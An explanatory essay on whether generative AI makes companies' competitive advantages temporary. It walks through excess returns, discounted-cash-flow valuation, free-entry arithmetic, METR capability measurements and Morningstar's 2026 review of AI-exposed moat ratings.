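# Generative AI, barriers to entry and the value of companies with lasting competitive advantages

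## What a moat is and how it enters the price of a share

A moat, or durable competitive advantage, is a structural feature that lets a company earn unusually high profits for many years despite rivals. The investor Warren Buffett popularised the word by comparing the businesses he likes to castles surrounded by deep water. A share is a claim on future profits, so a company that can hold off rivals for twenty years is worth much more than one with the same profit today and no moat. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code and images on request, has put some of that protection in doubt. If a small team can use AI to rebuild a product that took an established company years to develop, that company's shares could be worth less, because their price depends on decades of protected profit.

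Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, has become a test case. In autumn 2026 one developer used the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 to build open-source replacements for seven Adobe applications and projected that they would roughly match the originals within a month. *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the developer then conceded the project was not close to ready. In October the project's own roadmap put it at 45% ready for real work, with 2,300 to 4,100 hours of AI labour remaining. *When rebuilding software gets cheap* (Neely, 2026) reports that by late November the developers were claiming about 76% of Photoshop's breadth of features but only 46% professional readiness, almost unchanged from October if the two readiness figures measure the same thing.

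Neely argues that the real moat around established software was always the cost of rebuilding it, and that AI agents are causing that cost to collapse. He also grants that support, security and compliance are still expensive. The damage from a cheap copy depends on what else was keeping rivals out.

### Excess returns, and why they usually disappear

Suppose the owners of a software company have put $1,000 million of capital into it, and it earns $200 million a year after tax. Investors require a return of 9% a year because they could get about that elsewhere at similar risk. The normal return is therefore $90 million. The other $110 million is the excess return, which is profit above what investors require on the capital a company uses.

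The 9% required return is on the high side but ordinary. *Data Update 5 for 2026*, a survey by a finance professor at New York University (Damodaran, 2026), puts the required return for 80% of American listed companies between 5.26% and 9.88%.

If anyone can enter the market, an outsider who sees 200 earned on 1,000 can raise 1,000, build a similar product and charge less for it. A profit of 150 is still far more than 90, so the outsider gains by undercutting the incumbent (the company already there), which has to match the price or lose customers. The next entrant settles for 120. Entry stops when 1,000 of capital earns about 90, because nobody has a reason to enter for less. None of these entrants needs to be cleverer than the incumbent. The economist George Stigler thought no proposition in economic theory was more important than this tendency of returns to equalize under competition.

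A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that a new competitor faces but an established company does not. Suppose an entrant must spend 1,000 on the product and another 1,500 on certifying it and winning customers' trust. At today's prices it would earn 200 on 2,500, or 8%, so it stays out and the incumbent keeps earning 20%. If AI cuts the cost of building the product from 1,000 to 100, the entrant's total cost falls to 1,600 and its return rises to 12.5%, which makes entry worthwhile. But if certification and trust had cost 2,500, the same saving would leave the entrant with a return of 7.7%, too low to justify entry. Much of the disagreement about AI and moats is about how large costs like certification and trust are.

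The same reasoning applies when incumbents use AI to cut their costs. Damodaran (2026) points out in *Data Update 6 for 2026* that if competitors can buy the same tool, everyone's costs fall, and price competition then passes the savings on to customers. He cites American retail as a precedent. By his account, store chains first saw online selling as a benefit, but most of them did not survive it.

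Stigler's rule describes actual companies fairly well, with important exceptions. Damodaran finds that only 28% of some 48,000 listed companies worldwide earn more on their capital than it costs, but that count uses a single year's accounts and includes many young companies that have yet to reach a profitable size. Larger and older firms do better. In *Competitive Advantage Period*, a study from the investment manager Morgan Stanley, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) examined American companies outside finance with sales of at least $250 million. They found returns above the cost of capital in about half of all company-years since 1970. They also measured how fast unusual returns drift back toward the average, and found that about a fifth of the gap closes each year in information technology. If the invented company's return faded toward 9% at that pace, its excess of 110 would fall to about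 36 after five years.

That is an average, and some companies have kept high returns for decades. The persistence of high returns has risen a little since the 1990s. Mauboussin and Callahan cite work by the economists Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, who found that high returns drew new entrants into American industries until about 2000 and then largely stopped doing so. Gutiérrez and Philippon blame regulation that favours incumbents, while the economist James Bessen emphasises complex proprietary software that rivals struggle to copy. The difference matters here because AI can help rivals write software but can do little about licensing rules.

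### Five sources of advantage

Morningstar, an American investment research firm, rates more than 1,500 companies on their moats. Its *Economic Moat Ratings* lists five sources of advantage and gives an example company for each.

Switching costs are the money, time and risk a customer bears in changing supplier. Clients of Workday, which sells personnel software, have trained their employees to use it and have procedures that depend on it, so a rival has to undercut Workday by more than the cost of switching.

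A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Shoppers carry Visa cards because shops take them, and shops take them because shoppers carry them. A competitor could copy Visa's technology perfectly and still lack the shoppers and shops that make the card useful.

Intangible assets such as patents, brands and regulatory licences stop others from duplicating a product or let the owner charge more for it. Novartis, for example, has patents on its drugs. When a drug's patent expires, generic competition can push its price down by 80% or more.

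A company with a cost advantage can match any price its rivals set and still make more money than they do. McDonald's, for example, pays less for food and paper than smaller chains can.

Efficient scale describes a market with room for only a few suppliers. A second railway alongside Union Pacific's would be very expensive to build, and the two lines would share freight that supports only one, so the second line would be unprofitable even if no law prevented it.

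A company can hold several of these advantages at once, and they often reinforce each other. *2024 Moat Review* (Good and Burigana, 2025), Morningstar's annual account of its rating changes, describes makers of pumps, valves and aircraft engines whose reputation wins the first order and whose parts then become too risky for the customer to replace.

The list does not include the cost of writing the product as a separate source, which fits poorly with Neely's claim that the cost of rebuilding software was its real moat. Under Morningstar's scheme, if Photoshop became cheap to copy, Adobe would lose a barrier to entry but keep any protection it gets from other sources, such as the years designers have spent learning its tools. Development cost and these other sources are not completely separate, because cheaper development also brings more rivals to tempt customers away. Morningstar itself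 gave it as a reason when it lowered some software companies' ratings in 2026.

The ratings are forecasts of how long excess returns will last. "Narrow" means that Morningstar thinks a company will more likely than not earn them for at least the next 10 years. "Wide" means that it is confident they will last 10 years and thinks they will more likely than not last at least 20. Every other company is rated "none", and a famous brand or a long history is not enough by itself to earn a narrow or wide rating. Good and Burigana write that moats are about "durable—not necessarily high—returns on capital". In early 2025 nearly a fifth of the companies Morningstar covered had a wide rating, the largest share ever.

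A wide-moat rating requires analysts to look twenty years ahead, which is ambitious even for the sturdier companies Morningstar picks. From 1926 to 2025 the median American public company stayed on the stock market for 6.8 years, according to figures in Mauboussin and Callahan, though many left because they were bought, which is no sign of failure.

### From yearly cash to a share price

Shareholders ultimately own a claim on free cash flow, the cash left for investors after operating costs, taxes and investment. Cash that arrives later is worth less today. An investor who can earn 9% elsewhere can turn 100 now into 109 in a year, so 109 due in a year is worth 100 now. Converting a future amount into its value today is called discounting, and the 9% is the discount rate. At that rate, 100 due in ten years is worth 42 today, and 100 due in twenty years is worth 18.

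Suppose first that the invented company never grows and spends only enough to replace what wears out. Its free cash flow is then 200 every year. The present value of those payments is 200 / 0.09, or 2,222, because 2,222 invested at 9% yields 200 a year. The owners put in only 1,000. The other 1,222, more than half of the company's value, comes from its moat. It is the present value of the excess return of 110 a year if that return lasts for ever (110 / 0.09).

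Most companies grow. If next year's cash is C, growth is g a year and the required return is r, the value is

$$\frac{C}{1+r} + \frac{C(1+g)}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{C(1+g)^2}{(1+r)^3} + \dots = \frac{C}{r-g}$$

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1+g)/(1+r), so the sum is finite as long as g is below r. The value is then next year's cash divided by (r − g). Finance textbooks call this the Gordon growth model, after the economist Myron Gordon.

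A multiple is a company's market value divided by a yearly figure such as earnings, free cash flow or revenue. Dividing the formula by C gives the multiple of next year's free cash flow, 1 / (r − g). With a required return of 9%, the multiple is 1 / 0.05, or 20, if growth is 4%, and 1 / 0.09, or about 11, if there is no growth.

A moat also affects the value of growth, because growth requires investment and adds value only when that investment earns an excess return too. If new capital earns the same 20% as the old, the invented company must invest 40 to raise its profit by 4%, from 200 to 208. That leaves 160 of free cash flow, and the company is worth 160 / 0.05 = 3,200. If rivals hold the return on new capital to 9%, the same 8 of extra profit takes 89 of investment. Free cash flow drops to 111, and the company is worth 111 / 0.05, or about 2,222, the same as if it didn't grow at all.

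A buyer who pays 20 times a company's annual cash flow is paying mostly for cash that will arrive more than ten years later. If the cash starts at 1 a year and grows by 4% annually, the buyer has collected 12 of the 20 paid after ten years. A buyer who pays 11 for a flat 1 a year has collected 10 by then, nearly the whole price. After discounting, cash from after the tenth year still supplies 63% of the growing company's value, compared with 42% of the flat one's. Cash from after the twentieth year supplies 39% of the growing company's value.

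Analysts typically project cash flows year by year for up to ten years and then apply a formula like Gordon's to everything afterwards. The result of the formula, discounted to today, is the terminal value. Mauboussin and Callahan report that it commonly makes up 70% or more of a company's estimated value, and they warn that it is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. At a required return of 7%, raising assumed growth from 3% to 5% doubles it. Mauboussin and Callahan recommend using expected inflation as the long-run growth rate, so growth of 4% for ever is a generous assumption.

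Morningstar builds the moat into this calculation. Its model starts with a detailed forecast of five or ten years, followed by a stage of up to 15 years in which new investment still earns more than the cost of capital, and then a perpetuity in which it earns only the cost of capital. A stronger moat lengthens the middle stage. A lower moat rating can therefore reduce the estimated value even when the near-term forecasts don't change. In Morningstar's *Lower moat ratings on four ASX shares due to AI*, this happened to REA Group, an Australian property website, whose estimated value fell 8% when its moat rating was cut from wide to narrow.

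Investors can also run the calculation in reverse to work out what a share price implies about future profits. For the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, Mauboussin and Callahan split the price into the value of today's profits if they continued for ever and the value of future investments that earn excess returns. The second part averaged a third of the price from 1961 to 2025 and was nearly half at the start of 2026. Even that proportion understates how much of the price depends on keeping rivals out, because today's profits already include excess returns, like the 110 in the invented company's 200.

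For a single company, the reverse calculation estimates how many years of competitive advantage the share price implies. Microsoft's shares stood at around $370 on 31 March 2026, and Mauboussin and Callahan calculated that this price implied another 17 to 18 years. They assumed a required return of 9.1% and, after the first few years, profit growth of 11% a year. With slower growth, the advantage would have to last longer to justify the same price.

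## The case that AI makes competitive advantages temporary

*The Collapse of Terminal Value* (Palihapitiya, 2026) is the fullest statement of the view that AI makes every competitive advantage temporary. In this March 2026 post, Chamath Palihapitiya, founder of the investment firm Social Capital, asks as a thought exercise what shares would be worth if no company could credibly forecast its cash flow more than five years ahead. Microsoft's share price that month implied that its competitive advantage would last another 17 or 18 years. The post drew nearly 800,000 views within a day, according to a Forbes report reproduced in climateerinvest's *If AI Makes Every Moat Temporary* (2026).

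According to this argument, AI makes it cheap to build a product that competes with an established one and cheap for customers to switch to it. AI also reduces the number of employees those customers buy software for. The company that wins the customers is no safer than the one it displaced, because the next challenger will have a better AI model. Profits more than a few years away become impossible to forecast, so investors stop paying for them. Palihapitiya writes mostly about rivals, and other investors and academics have supplied the parts about customers.

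The claim that AI makes products cheaper to build is about production, while customers' willingness to leave and the number of users they pay for affect demand. Production costs and demand can change independently. If AI can copy a product perfectly but customers stay, the incumbent keeps most of its profit. If customers need half as many user accounts, the incumbent can lose revenue even though nobody has copied its product.

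### The cost of building a rival product

The best-known measure of how much work an AI model can do unaided comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). By then, the best models could finish work that takes a person several days. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), a pace that would increase it tenfold in a year.

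The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

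METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. They are self-contained, a computer can check the answers, and the human times are based on skilled people new to the project. Agents do worse on the messier work inside AI companies. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons on real work with estimates based on METR's chart, requiring 80% success in both. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so agents' performance on real work would be a year and a half behind if it improved as fast as their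 performance on METR's tasks, but Naam finds that it is improving more slowly.

Copying an existing product is easier than research, though, because the original shows what the copy should do and a developer can run the two side by side to find the differences. That makes cloning closer to METR's tasks than most office work is. The difficulty comes later, with faults that only show up in professional use, and the Adobe clones fall short at that stage.

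Deciding what to build takes judgment when there is no original to copy. METR asked models to design evaluations that its own researchers could use, and according to Faisal, its staff found none of the evaluations good enough. The newest models did much better than those of a year earlier. This evidence suggests that AI has already made imitation far cheaper but has done less to help entrants who need a better idea than the incumbent's.

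### Why customers might leave or buy less

Business software is a natural target because many of its customers are not especially happy with it. Drawing on discussions with senior executives, Jacobides and Puntoni (2026) write in *The 3 forces quietly dismantling the business model* that many companies keep paying for critical systems because moving away is painful. Switching costs let a supplier charge more than its rivals. Suppose a rival offers an equivalent product for 70 a year, moving to it costs 120, and the customer plans four years ahead. Ignoring discounting, moving costs 30 a year over the four years, so the incumbent can charge up to 100 a year before the customer gains by leaving.

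Now suppose AI agents can transfer the data, rebuild the connections to other programs and check that the new system gives the same answers as the old one. If that cuts the cost of moving to 40, the incumbent can charge only 80, so it loses a fifth of its revenue from this customer even if the customer stays. But the original 120 also includes retraining staff and the risk that something important, like the payroll, goes wrong. If those make up 80 of the 120, the incumbent can still charge 90 even when data transfer is free.

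A software company can lose users even without a new rival. Under seat-based pricing, a customer with 1,000 users at $50 each a month pays $600,000 a year. If AI agents let 600 people do the same work, the bill drops to $360,000. The investment firm Activant Capital points out that adding seats was a key part of how software companies grew for two decades. They sold to a small group of users and then expanded through the customer's workforce. TBPN Digest's *SaaS pocalypse* (2026), a summary of commentary on a technology talk show, gives the work-management company Monday.com as an example of a seller whose forecasts investors had begun to doubt for this reason. It also describes how the accounting firm KPMG pressed its own auditors to lower their fees because AI can automate much of the work. KPMG sells audits too, so its clients could make the same argument.

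The software supplier could respond by raising the price to $83 a seat or by charging for results. Jacobides and Puntoni expect a shift toward charging for results, quickly in call centres and more slowly in law or healthcare, where results are hard to measure. If the supplier still has a strong moat, the new pricing can recover much of the revenue it lost on seats, because the customer gets the same work done and saves on wages. The supplier can't do this if a cheap rival is available, so the damage from losing seats depends heavily on how easily customers can switch.

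Activant Capital thinks that no single threat is decisive and that the danger comes from several arriving together. A company that loses 20% of its seats, cuts its price by 20% and loses 10% of its customers keeps about 58% of its revenue (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9), though none of these changes would look fatal alone.

### How cheap entry limits what an incumbent is worth

Economists describe the limit with the free-entry condition: firms enter a market until the expected value of entering equals the cost. Let K be the cost of entry, p the chance that an entrant wins the customers, and V the value of having them. Entry stops when

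$$pV = K, \qquad \text{or} \qquad V = \frac{K}{p}$$

If V is higher than K/p, another firm can expect to gain by entering. Its entry then lowers V by pushing prices down, or lowers p because more firms are competing for the same customers. So the value of an incumbent's position can't stay above K/p for long.

Suppose entering a market costs $100 million and one entrant in ten succeeds. The incumbent's position can then be worth up to $1 billion before entry becomes profitable, because a 10% chance of winning $1 billion is worth $100 million. If AI cuts the cost of entry to $10 million and the chance of success stays at 10%, an entrant pays $10 million for a chance worth $100 million. Firms keep entering and cutting prices until the position is worth only $100 million. The incumbent loses 90% of its value, even though its product is as good as before.

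Crowding among entrants can cancel this effect completely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the customers will consider changing supplier, and every entrant is competing for that one opening. With ten entrants, each has a 1% chance of winning a position worth 1,000. That chance is worth 10, which is now the cost of entry, so nobody else enters. Together the ten entrants have spent 100, the same as a single entrant did before the cost fell tenfold. The incumbent is no more likely to lose its customers, so its position is still worth 1,000.

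| | Cost of entry ($ million) | Chance of winning | Most the position can be worth ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Cost falls tenfold, same chance | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Cost falls tenfold, some crowding | 10 | 4% | 250 |
| Cost falls tenfold, full crowding | 10 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Only the product, half the cost, gets cheaper | 55 | 10% | 550 |

The reason most entrants fail determines which row is most realistic. If their products aren't good enough, ten attempts are roughly independent, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But if buyers seldom consider an unknown supplier, the extra attempts mostly compete with each other. The last row includes the cost of selling and support, which AI may not reduce much.

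A customer that builds its own replacement for a vendor's software doesn't have to compete for buyers in a crowded market. Activant Capital counts this shift from buying to building among the main threats to software companies. The option to build limits what vendors can charge, even in a market that no startup could break into, though a customer that builds its own software also has to maintain it.

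An entrant can also reduce an incumbent's profit without winning any of its customers. TBPN Digest describes a startup that raises $10 million and spends a year building a credible alternative to a $1 billion company's product. The startup might accept a 30% profit margin where the incumbent earns 60%. If serving a customer costs either company $40, the incumbent charges $100 and the startup charges $57. The customer can show the incumbent the lower quote when the contract comes up for renewal. Matching that price would cut the incumbent's profit on the customer from $60 to $17, a fall of 71%.

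That calculation assumes that the startup and the incumbent have equal costs. A startup's low margin threatens the incumbent only if it comes with a low price. If the startup's margin is lower because serving a customer costs it 70, perhaps because it pays an AI developer every time someone uses the product, it has to charge 100 as well, and the incumbent has no lower price to match.

### Why the challenger might not last either

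Palihapitiya argues that AI also keeps the challenger from securing its position. This sets his argument apart from the points so far, which could describe an ordinary change of leadership, in which a new company takes over the old one's customers and its moat. While the challenger is using AI to overtake an incumbent, he writes, "someone is laying the foundation to use a better model to disrupt you." If an entrant rents its AI from a developer, the next entrant can rent the same AI. And if AI has made it easy for customers to leave the incumbent, they can leave the challenger just as easily.

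Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, was worth $30 billion in March 2026 after growing faster than almost any startup before it. Even so, its growth could stop because it now has to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Cursor's crossroads* (Garfinkle, 2026). Both companies also supplied models that Cursor's customers used. Cursor shows how exposed a successful newcomer can be, but the threat came from its own much larger suppliers, not from a constant stream of small challengers.

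Palihapitiya cites industries that investors have written down before as evidence that advantages can end abruptly. Newspaper companies' valuations fell from 12–15 times EBITDA (operating profit before depreciation) to 2–4 times between 2005 and 2015, as advertising moved online. Many were still earning money when investors marked them down, and several later went bankrupt. The price of a New York taxi medallion, the licence that allows a cab to pick up passengers on the street, fell from over $1 million to under $100,000.

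A taxi medallion was only a permit, so almost all its value was excess return, protected by a legal barrier to entry. The medallion's exclusive right to street pickups became much less valuable when passengers began using Uber to order cars by phone from drivers who needed no medallion, even though the law still protected that right. Newspapers' printing presses were also hard to copy, but this stopped protecting newspapers' profits once advertisers no longer needed the presses. A company can therefore lose its profits even if AI doesn't lower its barriers to entry, if AI gives customers another way to get what they want.

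Palihapitiya's other examples are department stores, whose valuations fell to 3 to 6 times free cash flow as Amazon grew, and oil producers, whose valuations fell to 4 to 6 times when investors feared that demand would disappear. Oil is a poor precedent because the large producers made record profits in 2022, and people who bought their shares at those multiples did very well.

In the other industries, the winners have mostly kept their lead. Google and Facebook have dominated online advertising for more than a decade, Amazon still leads American online retail, and Uber is still the largest American ride-hailing company. The precedents are good evidence that one new technology can end an advantage that looked permanent, but no evidence that the new winner will lose its own advantage within a few years. Palihapitiya's five-year limit depends on the winner losing it that quickly.

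Short-lived advantages would also discourage new entrants, because any profits they won would not last long. At a 9% required return, a profit of 100 a year is worth 913 if it lasts 20 years and 389 if it lasts five. An entrant with a 10% chance of success therefore has an expected gain of 91 in the first case and 39 in the second, before the cost of entry. If entry costs 50, nobody tries in the second case, and the incumbent regains some protection. If AI has cut the cost to 10, entry is worthwhile in both cases. The deterrent therefore works only where entry is still fairly expensive.

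Palihapitiya identifies a larger constraint and concludes that his own scenario would probably undermine itself. By his figures, the companies driving AI are committing $300 billion to $500 billion a year to infrastructure, which makes sense only if it earns returns for seven to fifteen years. If investors stopped paying for profits that far away, this investment would stop, AI would improve more slowly and competitive advantages would become durable again. He expects shorter cycles and occasional crises of confidence instead of a permanent change. But existing models would remain, so incumbents would still face cheap imitation even if they were spared the next wave of better challengers.

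### Profits that investors can't forecast

Brad Gerstner, founder of the technology investment firm Altimeter Capital, thinks investors have already reacted much as Palihapitiya imagined. According to TBPN Digest, Gerstner recalled that Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, had traded at 35 times free cash flow three years earlier because its cash flow was predictable. With AI improving every quarter, he said, investors had moved such forecasts into "the too hard bucket". Yet *Software Is Dead...Again...For Real this Time...Maybe?* (2026), from the software-share newsletter Clouded Judgement, found that the few software companies to have reported by early February had beaten expectations by the widest median margin in about three years.

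With a required return of 9% and steady growth, a company's free cash flow would have to grow by about 6% a year for ever to justify a price of 35 times that cash flow. Cash arriving after the tenth year would account for 77% of the price, which makes the price sensitive to doubts about the distant future. George (2026), in *There are only two paths left for software*, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, advises software companies to give investors results sooner. They can either add at least ten percentage points to their growth within 12 to 18 months through new AI products, or raise their operating margins to 40% or more. Raising margins is risky if Gerstner and Palihapitiya are right about competition, because a 40% margin attracts cheaper rivals.

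Uncertainty about future profits lowers a company's price only if investors demand a higher return for bearing the risk, or if bad outcomes have become more likely than good ones. If profit in year ten is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the average is 100, the same as if investors were sure of 100. Palihapitiya assumes that bad outcomes have become more likely than good ones. He doubts that the yearly chance of AI disrupting a company can realistically be put below 10%, and he calculates that chances of 10% to 30% make a company worth only about 2 to 7 times its free cash flow. He bases his 10% on what the industry says about the pace of innovation, and doesn't count how many companies have lost their advantage to AI.

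Cheap entry is a better reason for pessimism than the 10%, because it lowers an incumbent's high profits without raising its low ones. If a profit of 150 draws in rivals until only 100 is left, while a profit of 50 attracts nobody and stays at 50, the average drops from 100 to 75. Gerstner's condition for becoming enthusiastic about software again is demanding for the same reason. He wants to see AI speed up companies' revenue growth, and keep doing so as the models improve.

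## The case that most strong advantages survive

Palihapitiya doubts that any company's yearly chance of disruption by AI is below 10%. Morningstar, which rates companies' moats, thinks the danger depends heavily on where a company's advantage comes from. In March 2026 it finished reviewing 132 companies that its analysts considered exposed to AI, and about two-thirds kept their moat ratings. Some investors and academics are more optimistic and expect many incumbents to gain from AI, because an incumbent can use the same tools as a challenger and already has customers, data and a sales force.

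### Morningstar's review of 132 companies

Most of the 132 companies were in technology or related industries. According to Morningstar's *Markets brief*, analysts scored them on seven criteria, including the strength of their data, the resilience of their pricing, their customers' switching costs and their current position in AI. The scores supplemented Morningstar's usual method, in which a committee of about 20 analysts decides each rating.

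Morningstar downgraded 30% of the companies it reviewed, according to its *AI isn't an economic moat killer, but it will disrupt industries*. It cut 22 wide ratings, 20 to narrow and two to none, and 18 narrow ratings to none. It raised Cloudflare and CrowdStrike from narrow to wide. Its three other broad reviews in the previous 20 years, prompted by the 2007–09 financial crisis, the 2014–15 fall in oil prices and the covid-19 pandemic, each produced fewer downgrades, Morningstar (2026) reports.

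| Company | What it sells | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Software for managing customers | Wide | Narrow |
| Oracle | Databases and business software | Wide | Narrow |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal research and other professional information | Wide | Narrow |
| FactSet | Financial data and analysis tools | Narrow | None |
| Microsoft | Office software and cloud computing | Wide | Wide |
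| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | Narrow | Wide |
| Cloudflare | Delivery and protection of websites | Narrow | Wide |

Enterprise software, IT services and payroll processing took most of the cuts. Morningstar's *AI and Economic Moats* also lists Workday, Adobe and the payroll company ADP among the cuts. Cybersecurity, stock exchanges and specialised engineering software did better. For example, Morningstar expects AI to increase demand for Synopsys's chip-design software.

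Morningstar's wide and narrow ratings imply a lower disruption rate than Palihapitiya's 10% a year. Suppose a company has the same probability h, the disruption rate, of losing its advantage each year. Its chance of keeping the advantage for n years is then (1 − h)ⁿ. A wide rating requires better than even odds of lasting 20 years, so h must be below about 3.4%. A narrow rating requires better than even odds of lasting ten years, so h must be below about 6.7%. At 10%, the chance of lasting ten years is only 35%, so no company would qualify even for a narrow rating. Yet Morningstar's *27 US Stocks With Wide Moats* (2026) lists 27 companies traded in the United States that received a wide rating after the review.

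A rating is an analyst's judgment, though, which can change quickly and doesn't measure entry. On 3 February Anthropic released a legal plug-in for its AI model Claude, and Thomson Reuters's shares fell 16%. Morningstar kept the company's wide-moat rating. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* argued that the plug-in helped with contract reviews and briefings but had nothing to do with legal research, the foundation of the moat. In March Morningstar cut the rating to narrow.

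The two decisions are less contradictory than they look. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* describes the main threat as being to the company's tools for automating lawyers' work, which had become a major focus of its growth. Rivals could compete away the profits on those tools without copying the legal database.

Morningstar says that many of its software downgrades reflect uncertainty about the next decade rather than weaker results. Its analysts once thought it nearly certain that software companies would earn excess returns for ten years, and now think it only probable. The downgrades are therefore poor evidence that AI has already damaged these companies, and for the same reason the 90 unchanged ratings are poor evidence that AI won't do damage in the future.

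### Why network effects held up better than switching costs

Companies with network effects had the fewest downgrades relative to their number. Close to half of the companies that Morningstar downgraded had at some point owed their moat to switching costs. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because the review covered many software companies, and switching costs had long been a standard reason for crediting software companies with a moat. But there is a good economic reason to expect the two kinds of moat to fare differently.

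Switching costs arise once, when a customer leaves, and AI agents can reduce them by doing much of the work of switching. But a customer who leaves a product with a network effect also loses the benefit of that network, however easy it is to switch.

Suppose a marketplace is worth one cent a year to a buyer for every seller on it. An incumbent with 10,000 sellers is then worth $100 a year to each buyer, while a perfect copy of its software with 500 sellers is worth $5. If the copy is free and takes no effort to join, the incumbent can still charge up to $95 before a buyer gains by leaving. AI might let a startup build the copy in a week, but the startup would still have only 500 sellers. Morningstar makes this argument about Booking Holdings, the online travel company, whose business depends on having gathered many small hotels in one place. Better software does little to recruit those hotels.

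The example's weak point is its assumption that each buyer uses only one marketplace. An AI agent could search both and compare the results. Sellers would then have a reason to list on the copy as well, and if all 10,000 did so, the incumbent could not charge a premium. Booking faces the same danger from an agent that finds the same room through several channels, including the hotel's own website.

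The Australian property website REA Group has already lost its wide rating for a similar reason. REA makes money by selling prominent places in its lists of homes. A buyer who asks an AI system for a shortlist may never see those lists, so the places are worth less to the sellers who pay for them. REA could therefore lose some of its pricing power even if it keeps every home on its site. Morningstar also expects cheaper software development to help REA's rival Domain catch up on features.

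Network effects can also work in reverse. If half the sellers leave the marketplace in the example, it becomes worth half as much to each remaining buyer. Morningstar cut its moat rating for the Chinese search company Baidu from wide to none because it sees a cycle of this kind. As people search inside other apps and more material stays locked in them, Baidu's results become less complete, which gives users another reason to leave. Baidu's search revenue fell 18% in the third quarter of 2025, and Morningstar expects chatbots to take more of Baidu's searches over the next decade.

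CrowdStrike has a less direct network effect. It learns about attacks from its customers' computers, so a larger customer base improves its detection, which attracts more customers. But customers benefit from one another only through this better detection, and a large rival can collect attack data from its own customers. Morningstar also expects AI to increase attacks and therefore demand for security. Higher demand will help CrowdStrike's sales but also attract competitors.

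Some companies still earn a wide moat rating partly because of switching costs. *5 Stocks With Moat Rating Changes This Month* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that Morningstar raised Palantir, which builds data systems for companies and governments, to wide in November 2026 because of its switching costs and intangible assets. Palantir's software holds a working model of the customer's operations, so a failed replacement could disrupt them. AI may make such a system cheap to copy, but a customer would still have to trust the copy before switching to it.

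Adrian Helfert, an investment chief at Westwood, is much less confident in the traditional sources of advantage, including network effects. He scored 460 S&P 500 companies on their moats and their exposure to AI, then estimated which scores the stock market was rewarding. In Morningstar's *Why this US fund manager says AI threatens to destroy company moats*, he says that four of the five sources had almost no predictive power. Only physical cost advantages, such as factories and mineral reserves, clearly mattered.

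Helfert's study shows what investors feared in early 2026, not how the companies were doing. Shares in a payment network can fall while shops and shoppers keep using it as before. Energy companies and utilities own a lot of physical assets, but Helfert also expects them to profit from AI's demand for power. That could explain why their shares did well, even if physical assets protect profits no better than networks do.

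Morningstar has its own interests in this debate. It collects licence fees from funds that track an index of companies it rates as having wide moats. It also sells financial data, and in March its investors asked whether it had a moat that AI couldn't undermine, according to Morningstar's *2026 YTD Investor Questions* (2026).

### Why incumbents might gain

The economic argument that incumbents could profit from AI goes back to David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), which sought to explain why inventors so often lose the profits from their inventions to imitators. One of its cases was EMI, a British music and electronics company that introduced the CT scanner, which builds images of the body from X-rays. Hospitals needed training, support and servicing to use such a complicated machine. American medical equipment makers such as General Electric could provide these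 far better than EMI, which lost its lead within several years and left the business.

Training, support and servicing were complementary assets, the things a company needs besides the product to profit from it. Teece argued that when a product is easy to copy, the profits tend to go to whoever controls these assets. If AI makes software easy to copy, neither the incumbent's code nor the challenger's will be worth much. Customer relationships, support staff and reputation will be scarcer, and the incumbent usually has more of them.

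Some complementary assets don't protect their owners. Teece distinguished generic assets, which an entrant can buy or rent, from specialised ones, which have little use outside a particular product. A software startup can rent servers and payment processing on the day it opens, but a record of reliable service to hospitals takes years to build.

*AI and software* (2026), by the investment manager Baillie Gifford, gives examples that fit Teece's second category. Accountants recommend bookkeeping programs to small businesses, and a newcomer would struggle to win over thousands of accountants. The chief executive of Lumine, which buys specialist software companies, says that 95% of its business is with conservative telecoms companies, and that they won't replace a billing system that took 20 years to install just because an AI startup approaches them. An executive could be expected to say this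 about the firm's own customers, but the claim is plausible for billing, where a mistake affects every customer and the saving on software is small by comparison.

Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, apply the argument to Salesforce. An AI agent trying to close a sale needs the customer's history, which many large companies keep in Salesforce. If AI models become cheap and interchangeable, they argue, the data will be the scarce part. They also report that Agentforce, Salesforce's system of AI agents, reached $1.5 billion in annual recurring revenue within 18 months of its launch, up from $100 million. That is fast growth, but Agentforce still accounts for a small part of Salesforce's yearly revenue of more than $40 billion. Some of its revenue may also replace money that customers would otherwise have spent on per-user licences.

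Those who expect wide erosion can argue that Salesforce's profits will fall even if the data stays there. Baillie Gifford describes AI agents that work across several systems, doing what employees used to do by logging in to each one. The customer would still pay Salesforce to store the records, but it might buy fewer seats and have little use for the features that once justified the price. AI may also make some complementary assets cheaper to build. An entrant that uses AI agents to answer support questions and write documentation needs fewer staff to match an incumbent's service. Building a reputation is harder to speed up, because customers have to see the product work for years.

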